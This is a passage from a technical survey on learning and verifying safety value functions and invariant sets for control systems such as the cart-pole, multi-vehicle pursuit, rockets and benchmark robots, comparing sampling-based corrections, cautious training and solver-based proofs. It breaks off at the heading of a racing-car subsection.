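For the last column, Tan and colleagues used each network as a filter on a policy that picks actions at random. If Q for the random action is at least 50, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. This needs no model of the physics, since Q already reflects the state that the action leads to. A perfect filter would keep every run safe to the end.

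The plain network balanced the pole for 493 steps when it chose the actions, but runs that used it as a filter lasted only about 9 steps. Choosing an action only requires ranking the two options correctly, while filtering requires the value of each option to be on the correct side of 50. Adding 30 to every output would leave the ranking unchanged but would let many dangerous actions through the filter.

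The temporal-difference errors are averages over 10,000 sampled states, so they guarantee nothing, even though they look small on a scale of 100. Even if 2.43 were the largest mismatch anywhere, the bound above would allow an error of 243, more than the whole range of values. A lower mismatch also did not mean a better set, since supervision alone gave less than half the mismatch of bounding alone but also lower validity.

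Validity scores can make a set look better than it is, because a state outside the set cannot violate either condition and so always counts as valid. Even the empty set would score 1. All the violations are inside the set, so if both scores use similar samples, dividing the invalid share by the coverage gives the share of the set that violates a condition. This is about 68% for the plain network, 52% with bounding and 67% with supervision, so the plain network's high coverage is not a strength.

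Some of these violations, however, satisfy the successor condition. The test requires an action under which the margin V − R shrinks by no more than 10% in one step. With R = 50, a fall in value from 90 to 80 reduces the margin from 40 to 30, so the state counts as invalid even though its successor is still in the set. At this R, the theorem guarantees a pass only if ε is at most 2.6. For the bounded networks, the test uses the output before the bounding layer, which makes it stricter near the top of the range. A fall from 99 to 94.1 would pass if the test used the bounded values, but it fails on the outputs before that layer, so the validity scores are not fully comparable across settings.

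Combining bounding with supervision worked best. It raised validity to about 100% and matched or beat the three settings in the table on every measure except coverage. Supervision was essential for keeping unsafe states out of the set, as expected, since training otherwise includes no information about them. Exploration made the set larger.

Even the best filter did not keep every run safe. Tan and colleagues attribute this to validity being a score estimated from samples, not a proof. By a rough calculation, if 0.1% of states are bad and a run visits them at that rate, it has a 39% chance of visiting at least one in 500 steps. The threshold can also cause failures. By the paper's formula, a state that is bound to fail in 69 steps has a value of 50.02, so a threshold of 50 would admit states that fail that slowly even if the network were perfect.

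Tan and colleagues acknowledge that no guarantee can be proved while the dynamics are a complete black box. *From Learning to Safety* (2025) also learns a barrier function of the state and action from data, but adds a formal analysis of learning errors. It adapts input-to-state safety, a theory for bounding how far a disturbance of limited size can push a system outside its safe set, and treats the learning error as the disturbance.

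### From some safe action to a particular policy

The theorem's results about V* concern only the best available action. The set V* ≥ R is control invariant, but a given policy may still leave it. In the cart-pole test, the random policy needed the filter because it would otherwise leave the set almost at once.

To verify a given policy, one can keep the rewards and replace V* with the policy's own value function, the discounted sum of the rewards that the policy collects. By the same proof, the value is 1/(1 − γ) exactly at the states from which the policy stays safe forever, and a threshold in the gap gives the policy's largest inductive invariant.

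The difference is in H, which for V* is the longest time the best controller can delay an unavoidable failure. For a policy, H is the longest time the policy takes to fail from any state where it does fail, and this can be very long for a mediocre policy. Suppose a policy balances the pole well but lets the cart drift, and the cart reaches the end of the track after 500 steps. A better controller would not fail from the same starting state, so this failure does not affect the gap in V*. In the policy's own values, it leaves a gap of only 0.66.

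### Adding a penalty to a task

Few controllers are designed only to survive. Practitioners usually keep the task's rewards, subtract a large penalty for failure, and choose the penalty's size by trial and error. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, any penalty above some finite size makes every optimal controller avoid failure wherever that is possible and perform the task as well as any safe controller can.

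A rough bound shows why. Suppose each task reward is between 0 and 1, and a controller that makes a fatal mistake fails within H steps. At the moment of the mistake, a penalty p costs at least pγᴴ. The most that the mistake can gain in task rewards is 1/(1 − γ). Failing is therefore never worthwhile if

p > 1/((1 − γ)γᴴ).

At γ = 0.99 this is about 111 for H = 10, 273 for H = 100 and 15,200 for H = 500. As before, slow failures are a problem because discounting shrinks distant penalties.

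A penalty above this bound also separates the values of recoverable and doomed states, so a threshold can again pick out the safe set. Raising the penalty widens both the gap between these values and their overall range. The gap never exceeds a fraction γᴴ of that range, so a network gains little relative precision from a very large penalty.

Massiani and colleagues deliberately set aside approximation errors. They warn that a very large penalty can hinder exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Their result applies to optimal controllers, so it does not certify a trained policy that is only close to optimal.

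### Labels instead of values

Since only one side of the threshold or the other matters, a network could learn that answer directly. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, give each state and action a label b, which is 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. The labels must satisfy an equation without a discount:

b(x, a) = 1 if x is unsafe, and otherwise the smallest b(x′, a′) over the actions a′ available in the next state x′.

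In words, an action is unsafe if the system has already failed or if every action at the next state is unsafe. Like the undiscounted equation for worst-case values, this equation has several solutions, including one that labels everything unsafe. Castellano and colleagues prove that in any other solution, the states with at least one action labelled 0 form a control invariant set that contains no unsafe states.

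If b(x, a) = 0, then x is not unsafe and the next state has an action labelled 0, so the next state is also in the set. Any policy that never takes an action labelled 1 therefore keeps the system in the set. To show that the set is an inductive invariant of a given policy, it is enough to check that the policy's action is labelled 0 at every state in the set.

Solutions can still differ in how much they leave out. The theorem also shows that no state outside the set can lead into it, but a solution can leave out a whole group of safe states if no other state leads into the group. For example, a car parked at a distance of 3 may have either label, provided that every state leading to it has the same label.

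Castellano and colleagues avoid discounting because it makes safety critics less accurate, and a set that is only approximately safe isn't guaranteed to stay safe. This concern applies fully to worst-case values, because discounting changes their zero level set. With Tan and colleagues' rewards, discounting narrows the gap but leaves the ideal set unchanged as long as H is finite.

The labels also avoid the difficulty with the jump. The method rounds the network's output, a number between 0 and 1, so a continuous network can produce an abrupt change of label. Training alternates between computing labels from the equation and fitting the network to them, until the network's predictions match every label in the collected data. The data include states known in advance to be safe, which helped prevent the network from labelling everything unsafe. In preliminary tests on an inverted pendulum,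 the method outperformed a well-known discounted critic.

But agreement on the data does not guarantee agreement at every state. The theorem applies only to exact solutions, and because labels have no margin to absorb an error, a single wrong label outside the data can break the successor condition.

### Random dynamics

When the next state is partly random, the proof has to use averages. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) connects rewards to a proof of this kind, called a supermartingale certificate. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.

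They describe tasks with pairs of sets A and B: a run that visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often. If A is the set of all states and B is a charging station, for example, the robot must keep returning to charge. A certificate consists of a set I and a function W, never negative on I, such that:

- the system starts in I and stays in I at every step, both with probability 1;
- in states of I that are in A but not in B, the expected value of W falls by at least a fixed amount δ;
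- in states of I outside both A and B, the expected value of W does not rise.

W may rise in B. If a run kept visiting A without ever visiting B again, W would have to fall below zero in expectation, which is impossible.

For the charging robot, the reward is 1 at the station and 0 elsewhere. Abate and colleagues prove that W = 1/(1 − γ) − V^π is a valid certificate if the policy stays in I and reaches the station with probability 1, and the expected time to get there is bounded. Here V^π is the expected discounted sum of rewards under the given policy. The certificate works because discounting reduces the next reward less as the robot gets closer to it, so V^π rises on average and W falls.

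For other tasks, one version of the method also rewards states from which the run will never visit A or B again, but finding those states is usually unrealistic. A second version needs only the task description. It rewards states in B, penalises states in A that are outside B, and applies the discount only in states in A or B.

In one of their examples, a number starts at 100 and halves at every step, plus random noise between −0.1 and 0.1. It must settle between −1 and 1 without first dropping below −1. After seven steps it is between 0.58 and 0.98, whatever the noise. With γ = 0.99, W starts at 100 × (1 − 0.99⁷) ≈ 6.8, falls by at least about 0.94 at each step until the number settles, then stays at 0.

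The value function supplies W but not I, which must satisfy the start and successor conditions with "probability 1" added. Abate and colleagues treat finding I as a separate problem, but for a pure safety task it is the whole problem. Such a task can be expressed by making failure a state that the system can never leave, letting A consist of that state, and leaving B empty. If I contained the failure state, W would have to keep falling by δ there forever, which is impossible, so I must exclude that state. Any constant W then completes the certificate. The invariant therefore provides the proof of safety, while the learned values help to prove that something good keeps happening.

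The experiments used a 20 × 20 grid in which a move goes in the intended direction two-thirds of the time and sideways otherwise. For each of eight tasks, Abate and colleagues tested one policy that succeeds with probability 1 and one that does not. They took the reachable states as I and computed the values exactly by solving linear equations. The certificates passed for every policy that succeeds with probability 1 and failed for all the others. An independent model checker, PRISM, confirmed the success probabilities, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 for the policies that did not always succeed.

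With learned values, the check would be harder to pass. If the estimate of W is wrong by up to η, the expected change in one step can be wrong by up to 2η. The second condition tolerates this error as long as 2η is less than δ. The third tolerates no such error in the example above, because W stays exactly constant once the number has settled, so even a slight error can make it appear to rise. Abate and colleagues leave open how estimation errors affect the check and how to correct them. A function that passes the check is a valid certificate however it was obtained.

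Staying in I with probability 1 is also a strong requirement, and a system exposed to rare gusts of unlimited strength may have no useful set that meets it. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025), by Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, allows the system to leave I with some probability. A second function bounds that probability, so the proof gives a lower bound on the chance of success instead of certainty.

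## High-dimensional vehicles: correcting a learned value function by sampling

The braking car has two state variables and the cart-pole has four. Three cars that must avoid one another have nine, because each car has two position coordinates and a heading. Conventional solvers cannot compute a safety value function for a system this large, so researchers train a network to approximate it and then run simulations to find out how far they can trust the approximation. The resulting statistical guarantee bounds the share of unsafe states in a set, but it does not prove that the set is an inductive invariant.

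### Replacing the grid with a network

A conventional solver stores one value for each point on a grid of states. With 101 points per variable, three variables need about a million points, six need a trillion, and nine need 10¹⁸. At four bytes per value, the nine-variable grid would take up over four million terabytes. A coarser grid does not solve the problem, because a million points spread over nine variables leaves fewer than five per variable. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) reports that attempts with seven variables on very coarse grids quickly accumulated numerical errors.

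DeepReach uses a network that takes a state x and a time t and outputs a value. High values are safe, the reverse of the convention for the braking car. Let l = −h. For the three cars, l is the smallest distance between any two of them minus the collision distance. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l reached from x between time t and a fixed final time T if the controller always takes the best action. A state is safe until T if its value is above 0.

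In continuous time, V satisfies the equation

min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0, where H = max over actions a of ∇V · f(x, a).

If there is a disturbance, H also takes the worst case over it. The sum ∂V/∂t + H is the rate at which V changes along a run under the best action. By the equation, then, V stays constant while the worst moment is still ahead and can rise only where V = l, when the worst moment is now. This is the continuous-time form of the recursion for the braking car.

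In each training round, DeepReach samples about 65,000 random states and times and adjusts the network to bring the left-hand side closer to 0. It needs no correct values from a solver. As with the braking car, constant functions can satisfy the equation. DeepReach rules them out by training the network to match l at time T, where the correct value is known, and then working backwards in time.

Because the equation contains derivatives, the network's slopes have to be accurate as well as its values. A ReLU network has a constant slope on each linear piece, so Bansal and Tomlin use sine activation functions instead. On a pursuit problem with a known solution, the alternatives (ReLU, tanh and sigmoid) had errors about ten times as large. Training took 16 hours for three variables, 20 for nine and 25 for ten. In the nine-variable problem, one vehicle chased two others. The network found dangerous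 states in which the pursuer forces the other two to collide, which an analysis of each pair of vehicles misses.

Bansal and Tomlin don't expect the method to avoid exponential growth in general, and they acknowledge that prediction errors make guarantees difficult. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) proves that the learned function converges to the true one as the training loss goes to zero, but in practice the loss never reaches zero.

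### Raising the threshold until the failures are gone

A learned value function Ṽ also defines a policy π̃, which takes the action that increases Ṽ fastest. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) test Ṽ by simulating runs under π̃. A run that starts from a state Ṽ marks as safe should not fail.

Let J(x) be the smallest l on the run that starts at x at time 0 and follows π̃ until T. Apart from the sign and the time limit, this is the safety value function of π̃. The correction δ is the most favourable learned value of any state from which π̃ fails:

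δ = max{Ṽ(x, 0) : J(x) ≤ 0}.

The corrected set consists of the states with Ṽ(x, 0) > δ. It contains no state from which π̃ fails before T, because every such state has a learned value of at most δ.

In an invented example, five states have learned values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1, and the runs from the third and fifth end in a collision. Then δ is 0.4, and only the first two states remain. The state with the value 0.2 is also safe, but a single threshold for the whole state space cannot keep it while removing the one at 0.4.

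Unlike the uniform error ε in the braking-car section, δ depends only on which runs fail, so finding it doesn't require the true values. If Ṽ is within ε of J everywhere, a failing state has a learned value of at most ε, so δ ≤ ε. If the network is too cautious, δ can be negative, and the correction then enlarges the set.

Finding δ exactly would mean searching every failing state, which is intractable for a general network. Lin and Bansal estimate it by sampling:

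1. Draw N random states whose learned value is above the current threshold. In the first round, draw from all states.
2. Simulate π̃ from each of them until time T.
3. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failing states and repeat. If none fails, stop.

The procedure usually stops after three or four rounds. By a result from scenario optimisation, a theory of making decisions from random samples, at most a fraction p of the final set is then unsafe, with confidence 1 − β, provided that

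N ≥ (2/p)(ln(1/β) + 1).

For p = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 75,683.

This sample is enough because, if more than one state in a thousand led to failure, the chance that all 75,683 random states would pass would be below 0.999⁷⁵⁶⁸³, or about 10⁻³³. The procedure may test several sets before one passes, which multiplies the chance of a false pass by the number of rounds, but the result is still negligible. N doesn't depend on the number of state variables, which makes sampling especially attractive for large systems. But N grows in proportion to 1/p, so no number of samples brings p down to zero.

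### Cars and a rocket

To test the correction on a bad network, Lin and Bansal deliberately undertrained one, for 8,000 rounds instead of 100,000. The system was a car with three state variables that had to steer around an obstacle of radius 0.25. The estimate of δ was 0.3728, more than the obstacle's radius. Most of the errors were at headings close to one direction, but the higher threshold removed safe states at every heading.

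They then trained a second network to predict where the failures would be, divided the states into ten groups by its predictions, and estimated a separate δ for each group. This made the safe set 35% larger. The second network doesn't have to be accurate, because the sampling test still applies to each group. When fully trained, the original network needed almost no correction (δ = −0.0016).

The correction removed 26% of the learned safe set for the nine-variable system of three cars, compared with 10% for a three-variable car that had to reach a target. Lin and Bansal also corrected the learned value function for a six-variable rocket that had to land in a given zone.

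In a check of a million new states drawn from each corrected set, 32 led to failure for the fully trained car avoiding the obstacle, and 5 each for the three cars and the rocket. These counts are far below the 1,000 that the guarantee allows, but they show that the sets still contain states from which the policy fails.

### Accepting some failures in the sample

A method that accepts only a sample without failures is sensitive to outliers. One badly misjudged state can force the threshold up and remove a large part of the set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, instead choose a set, sample N states from it, and count the failures k. The unsafe fraction is then at most p, with confidence 1 − β, if

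∑ᵢ₌₀ᵏ (N choose i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true fraction were p. When this chance is below β, a true fraction of p or more would be unlikely to produce so few failures. For a set chosen in advance, this gives the standard upper confidence limit for a proportion.

In one example, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, which is 0.0198%. The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.021% at 90% confidence. Because there are so many samples, raising the confidence to 1 − β with β = 10⁻¹⁶ increases the limit only to about 0.027%.

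For the three cars, tolerating failures increased the safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81 of the state space, while the guaranteed safe share fell from 99.999% to 99.974%. The permitted share of unsafe states therefore rose from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,800. Whether the larger volume justifies the added risk depends on how often the vehicles will start and how harmful a collision would be.

The 2023 paper derives the same limit from conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's errors on held-out examples to bound its error on a new example from the same source. Here the held-out examples are simulated runs. In the conformal argument, the safe share of the set has a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, and cutting off a lower tail of probability β gives the formula above. Lin and Bansal prove that the link between the two theories holds in general. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't strengthen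 the guarantee, but it also gives the average safe share, (N − k)/(N + 1), which is 99.980% in the example.

The correction removes less volume from the safe set when the learned value function is better. Lin and Bansal therefore retrain the network on the simulated values J, weighting errors on the cautious side a thousandth as much as errors on the unsafe side. The table shows the volumes that they could guarantee to be 99.99% safe.

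| System | Variables | Safe volume before retraining | Safe volume after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last case, no threshold on the original function met the requirement.

### Why the corrected set is not an invariant

If a start state is drawn at random from the corrected set, with the same distribution as the samples, and π̃ controls the system from then on, the chance of failure before T is at most p. This bound holds with confidence 1 − β and doesn't cover failures after T. It also doesn't prove that any individual state is safe. If a vehicle always starts in one small corner that makes up 0.1% of the set, a guarantee with p = 0.001 would allow every one of its runs to fail.

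Nobody has checked the successor condition either, and knowing δ exactly would not establish it. In the braking car example, the threshold on the discounted values that removed every doomed state left only safe states, but the car could still drive out of that set.

A set corrected by sampling can be worse than this because it may still contain states from which the policy fails, as the checks with a million states confirmed.

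This matters little if an operator checks the value once, before a manoeuvre that ends by T, and π̃ then drives throughout, but it matters a great deal for a filter that evaluates the function at every step. Such a filter lets another controller drive until the learned value approaches the threshold, then hands over to π̃. The handovers therefore happen near the edge of the set, where states are most likely to be misjudged. Since the other controller brought the system there, these states are not a random sample of the set, and the bound p doesn't apply to them.

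### Testing the filter as a whole

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) address this problem by subtracting a margin q from the learned value. To choose q, they simulate the safe policy from held-out states and record how much the learned value overestimates each result. They set q large enough to cover most of the overestimates. With 999 held-out states and an error rate of 5%, for example, q is the 950th smallest overestimate. The filter allows the ordinary controller's action only if the learned value of the next state exceeds q.

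The 5% applies to a single prediction, so a long run could easily contain an error. It may not hold even for single predictions, because the held-out states come from runs with the uncorrected filter. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting q changes when the filter intervenes and so which states the system visits. They also measure overestimates against a discounted result, which can count as safe even for a doomed state, as it did for the braking car at (9, 4). A function could therefore have no overestimates and still let doomed states through.

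The second stage avoids these difficulties by testing complete runs of the finished filter. Each run starts from a new state drawn at random from the distribution expected in deployment and is scored by its worst undiscounted margin. The resulting guarantee covers the system as it will operate, including every switch between controllers. But it only bounds the probability of failure, and a strict bound takes many runs. For example, showing with 90% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails takes about 2.3 million runs without a failure.

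Tabbara and colleagues also try an ensemble of networks trained from different random initial weights, each with its own q. The ordinary controller keeps control as long as at least one network classifies the next state as safe. If none does, the filter follows the policy of the network with the highest corrected value. This rule favours networks that overestimate safety. If each of five networks overestimates by more than its margin 5% of the time, the highest corrected value could be too high up to 25% of the time, so an ensemble needs the second-stage test at least as much as a single network does.

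### Training the function to be cautious

All these corrections come after training, whereas *ConDR* (2026), by Givens, Johnson and colleagues, changes the training. DeepReach penalises deviations from the governing equation equally in both directions, so its errors can easily make an unsafe state look safe.

Some earlier methods add training labels from model predictive control, which simulates many plans over a short period and picks the best. The worst moment of the best run gives an approximate value for the starting state. A version called MADR includes an adversary and penalizes the network for classifying a state as safe when its simulated run failed. These labels guide the network's training, but they don't prove that its estimates are cautious.

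The first of ConDR's two changes is to compute the value by subtracting from l the product of the remaining time and a positive network output. The value therefore provably never exceeds l, whatever the network's weights, so the function never classifies an already unsafe state as safe.

The second change concerns the rest of the run. The original equation requires that the value never fall along the best run, whereas ConDR trains the network so that the value rises at a rate of at least m wherever it is below l. On its own, this requirement has a useless solution in which every state counts as unsafe, and the network learned that solution when Givens and colleagues left out a term designed to prevent it.

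They prove that the exact solution of the altered problem is never above the true value and is at most mT below it. This is because the exact solution treats the vehicle s seconds ahead as if it were m·s closer to a collision, which can only lower the value, and s is at most T. The exact solution therefore never classifies an unsafe state as safe.

Training, however, only encourages the network to be cautious and does not guarantee it. If the value along the best run fell no faster than a rate r at every state and time, raising the threshold by rT would restore the proof. Givens and colleagues estimate r from 200,000 random points and have 99.9% confidence that this bound holds at 99% of points. They do not present the result as a formal certificate. At the remaining 1% of points, the value could fall faster than r by any amount, and a run may pass through those points.

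ConDR's network was more cautious in practice. On a pursuit problem with three variables, it misclassified 0.09% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.22% for DeepReach. With six variables, the rates were 0.06% and 1.23%. In exchange, ConDR misclassified more safe states as unsafe, 0.65% compared with 0.32% with six variables.

Givens and colleagues also used each function as a filter that checks the value at every step. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision. Every run in the first four rows began in a state known to be safe, but the starting states in the last two rows were not verified.

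| Test | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, simple pursuer | 17.8% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 variables, learned adversary | 21.5% | 4.0% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| 6 variables, simple pursuer | 14.0% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| 6 variables, learned adversary | 16.0% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Three cars, 9 variables | 15.5% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | 8.5% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 5.2% |

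ConDR had the fewest collisions in every test. But with six variables and a learned adversary, 7.8% of its runs from safe states ended in a collision, even though it misjudged only 0.06% of unsafe states. The share of misjudged states is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will perform. Late handovers may explain some of the collisions, and poor overrides may explain others, since the filter computes the overriding action from the slope of the same imperfect value function.

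Raising DeepReach's threshold provides some of the same caution. In the three-variable problem, the other methods could also avoid all collisions with a simple pursuer, but only by intervening 60% to 80% more often than ConDR. In the six-variable problem, ConDR's unsafe set was no smaller than DeepReach's when both methods' thresholds were set to miss at most 1% of unsafe states. However, ConDR's filter had fewer collisions at every threshold tested.

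The margin m also protects against errors in the model. Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the filter assumed, by the same fraction. Collision rates stayed roughly level until that fraction reached about m, then rose. With m = 0, the filter got worse almost as quickly as DeepReach's.

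## Benchmark robots and a racing car: retraining until the conditions are proved

The sampling corrections in the previous section leave a small share of bad states in the learned set, but an inductive invariant cannot contain any. Yang and colleagues remove them by retraining the value function on counterexamples until a complete search finds no more. Because that search is slow, they run it only after a faster one stops finding counterexamples.

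### Three stages of training

The first stage, pre-training, fits a network V̂ to the discounted recursion for the worst future value of h, with γ = 0.9. Because of the discount, the resulting set is likely to be invalid even if the fit is good.

The second stage searches for counterexamples in batches of 1,000. Each search starts at a random state in the zero level set and moves within the set to increase h(x) for the exclusion condition or V̂(f_π(x)) for the successor condition. If that quantity rises above 0, the state is a counterexample and goes into the training data.

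These searches tend to stall at the edge of the set. The system hardly moves in one short time step, so V̂(x) and V̂(f_π(x)) increase in almost the same direction. The search therefore heads straight for the edge, then takes smaller and smaller steps to avoid crossing it. Yang and colleagues turn the search as it nears the edge so that it moves along the edge to places where counterexamples may be. On the cart-pole, this cut retraining from 62,600 iterations to 2,400. On a six-variable robot arm, their method was the only one of three search methods to succeed within 100,000 iterations.

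When the batches have contained no counterexamples for a while, the third stage begins, and a mixed-integer solver checks the whole state space. If it finds a counterexample, training returns to the second stage. If it finds none, both conditions are proved. The loop is not guaranteed to end, because new corrections may keep undoing old ones, or the solver may run out of time.

### The two queries

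The solver looks for a solution to either of these problems, where X is a box containing all the states under study:

- Exclusion: find x in X with V̂(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) ≥ 0.
- Successor: find x in X with V̂(x) ≤ 0 and V̂(f_π(x)) ≥ 0.

If neither has a solution, the zero level set meets both conditions. (The proof also needs every successor to lie in X, since the queries cover no states outside it. Yang and colleagues assume this by treating X as the whole state space.)

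Each ReLU neuron enters the queries as an on/off switch d and four linear constraints, as described in the section on neural network controllers. For an input z between −2 and 3, the constraints on the output y are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 3d, y ≤ z + 2(1 − d).

A neuron whose input cannot change sign anywhere in X needs no switch, because it is always on or always off.

The paper prints the second constraint as y ≤ z, presumably by mistake. Together with y ≥ 0, this would rule out every state where the neuron is off, and the solver could then report a false condition as proved.

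The successor query contains V̂ twice, with f_π in between. Yang and colleagues use two layers of 32 neurons for each network, so if f_π also includes a network, the query has up to 192 switches, not counting the controller's limits. To keep the number of possible patterns down, they shift each sampled state slightly during pre-training and penalise every neuron that turns on or off as a result. The penalty reduced the number of linear pieces about fivefold in the dynamics networks and fourfold in the value networks. For a quadrotor model, the final check took 2.9 seconds with the penalty, but without it the process exceeded the two-hour limit.

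### Why the check needs a margin

Both queries use "≥ 0" instead of "> 0", so the solver can reject a valid set because equality holds at its edge, as in the braking car example.

Numerical tolerance makes the check even stricter. Solvers accept a solution that breaks a constraint by a tiny amount τ, so a value of τ passes as "at most 0" and a value of −τ passes as "at least 0". The solver finds no solution to the successor query only if every state with V̂ ≤ τ has a successor with V̂ < −τ, so the learned value must fall at every step that starts at the edge of the set.

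The retraining loss encourages the network's value to fall like this, although the true safety value function does not. For each successor counterexample, the loss is V̂(f_π(x)) − V̂(x), so training pushes the value at the next state below the value at the current one. The network starts by approximating V^π, and retraining turns it into something closer to a barrier function.

This kind of tolerance can only cause false alarms, so Yang and colleagues treat floating-point error as a threat to completeness. In principle, though, rounding inside a solver could also hide a real counterexample.

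### Results on nine tasks

Yang and colleagues tested the method on nine control tasks, which they published as a benchmark called Cersyve-9. The pre-trained networks usually had many counterexamples. On the double integrator, a mass pushed along a line, the pre-trained set was larger than the largest possible invariant, so it could not be valid. After retraining, the solver proved both conditions on all nine tasks.

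The last column of the table gives the share of safe states that the proved set contains. Here a state counts as safe if a 100-step simulation from it stays safe. Retraining time includes any failed checks.

| Task | State variables | Retraining | Solver checks | Final check | Safe states in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 1 | 0.5 s | 94.0% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 1 | 3.9 s | 96.2% |
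| Unicycle | 3 | 175 s | 1 | 11.6 s | 91.1% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 s | 4 | 1.4 s | 75.0% |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 55 s | 1 | 2.9 s | 90.6% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 83 s | 1 | 171.5 s | 40.4% |
| Point mass | 4 | 322 s | 4 | 48.2 s | 59.4% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 2 | 311.9 s | 87.2% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 15 | 5.5 s | 40.3% |

The robot dog illustrates the kind of error that retraining corrects. An earlier, unverified value network for the same robot gave a negative value to a state from which the dog then hit an obstacle. The value rose during the run and eventually became positive, so the run started inside the set and left it. The verified network's values were positive throughout the run.

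Little of this concerns learned policies, however. In eight of the tasks, the policy is a linear controller with limits on its output. The robot dog has a trained policy, but the solver never checks it. Yang and colleagues recorded the dog's movements under that policy, fitted a network to the recorded steps, and used this network as f_π.

The proofs also depend on approximations in seven of the nine tasks. These tasks have nonlinear dynamics or a nonlinear safety constraint, which Yang and colleagues replaced with fitted networks so that the solver could handle them. The proofs apply to the original equations only for the double integrator and lane keeping.

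The user still has to check the start condition. On the cart-pole and the robot arm, the proved set leaves out about 60% of the safe states, so a realistic range of initial states may well not fit inside it.

### Why the set shrinks

Retraining can satisfy both conditions by emptying the set. For an exclusion counterexample, the loss raises V̂(x) until the state leaves the set. For a successor counterexample, the loss depends only on the difference between V̂(f_π(x)) and V̂(x), so the network can raise both values as long as it raises V̂(x) more. Raising the value at one state also tends to raise it at nearby states, and neither loss brings those values back down.

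Some of the states that drop out are safe, since a set of safe states need not meet the successor condition, as the set containing only (10, 4) showed for the braking car. A successor counterexample may be a safe state whose successor is also safe but has too high a learned value. Lowering the successor's value would be the better repair, but training can reduce the loss just as well by removing the first state from the set.

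Without a countermeasure, the set shrank to nothing for the robot arm, to only 1.4% of the safe states for the cart-pole, and to 18% for the point mass.

An older remedy lowers V̂ at randomly chosen states, which can bring doomed states back into the set. Yang and colleagues lower it only at entering states, which are safe states outside the set whose next state is inside it. Adding such a state to an invariant always gives another invariant, because the state is safe and its next state is already in the set.

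For the braking car, the crude guess V̂ = v² − d gives a valid set, but it leaves out (3, 2), from which the car stops just in time. The next state, (1, 1), is in the set, so (3, 2) is an entering state and can be added. Adding it makes (6, 3) an entering state, and adding (6, 3) does the same for (10, 4). Repeating this would eventually add every state from which the car can stop.

Training the network to add one state to the set may also add nearby states, so the method treats x as an entering state only if h(x) and V̂(f_π(x)) are both at most −0.01. The set is still unproved at this stage, so some entering states may eventually lead to a safety violation, and the final check has to catch them.

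The share of safe states in the set rose to 40.4% on the cart-pole, compared with 20.7% for the random method. On the robot arm, both methods reached about 40%, but the random method needed three times as many iterations.

### Searching for regions instead of points

A batched search can miss counterexamples that are far from its starting points. The solver then starts too early and takes a long time to find a single counterexample, after which the network has to be retrained. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) look for whole regions of counterexamples instead.

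The method first labels random states according to whether they violate either condition, then trains many decision trees on different random selections of these states. Each tree divides the state space into boxes, and the method keeps the boxes that the trees consistently label as violating. With high confidence, these boxes cover at least a chosen share of the violating volume, such as 95%. The method then samples training states from the boxes and keeps only those that an exact check confirms are counterexamples. Errors in the boxes therefore waste some samples but never put a false counterexample into the training data. The mixed-integer solver still provides the final proof.

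Clement and colleagues compared this method with Yang and colleagues' method on four of the nine tasks and a new racing task, with three random initialisations for each. They retuned both methods. The table shows the average share of safe states in the proved set and the average total time.

| Task | Point search: safe states | Point search: time | Region search: safe states | Region search: time |
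|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 219 s | 97.4% | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 94.3% | 5,793 s | 94.6% | 1,287 s |
| Cart-pole | 45.9% | 8,326 s | 45.0% | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 7,955 s | 69.9% | 1,732 s |
| Racing car | no proof | over 150 min | 61.6% | 1,729 s |

Among the tasks that both methods finished, only the robot arm shows a large difference in set size. On the cart-pole, the 0.9-point difference is well within the spread between runs, nearly 5 points for each method. Clement and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement there to the boxes, whose sides are parallel to the axes and fit the cart-pole's curved boundaries poorly.

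The speed comparison is less convincing. In their own paper, Yang and colleagues reported about 4 minutes for retraining and verification on the cart-pole and 14 minutes on the robot arm. These times are shorter than the new method's, but the sets were smaller and the machines were different. Clement and colleagues also tuned both methods for large sets and few solver checks, not for speed. Their 150-minute limit can't have applied to every run, because the point search's three runs on the robot arm averaged 7,955 seconds with a standard deviation of 10,340. The standard deviation could not be that large if every run had stayed under 9,000 seconds (150 minutes).

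A separate test shows that the boxes themselves help. When Clement and colleagues replaced them with uniform random sampling and changed nothing else, they got no proof for the robot arm within 5,000 iterations. With the boxes, the proof took 2,129 iterations on average. Violations are rare in a six-dimensional space, so random samples seldom hit them.

### The racing car

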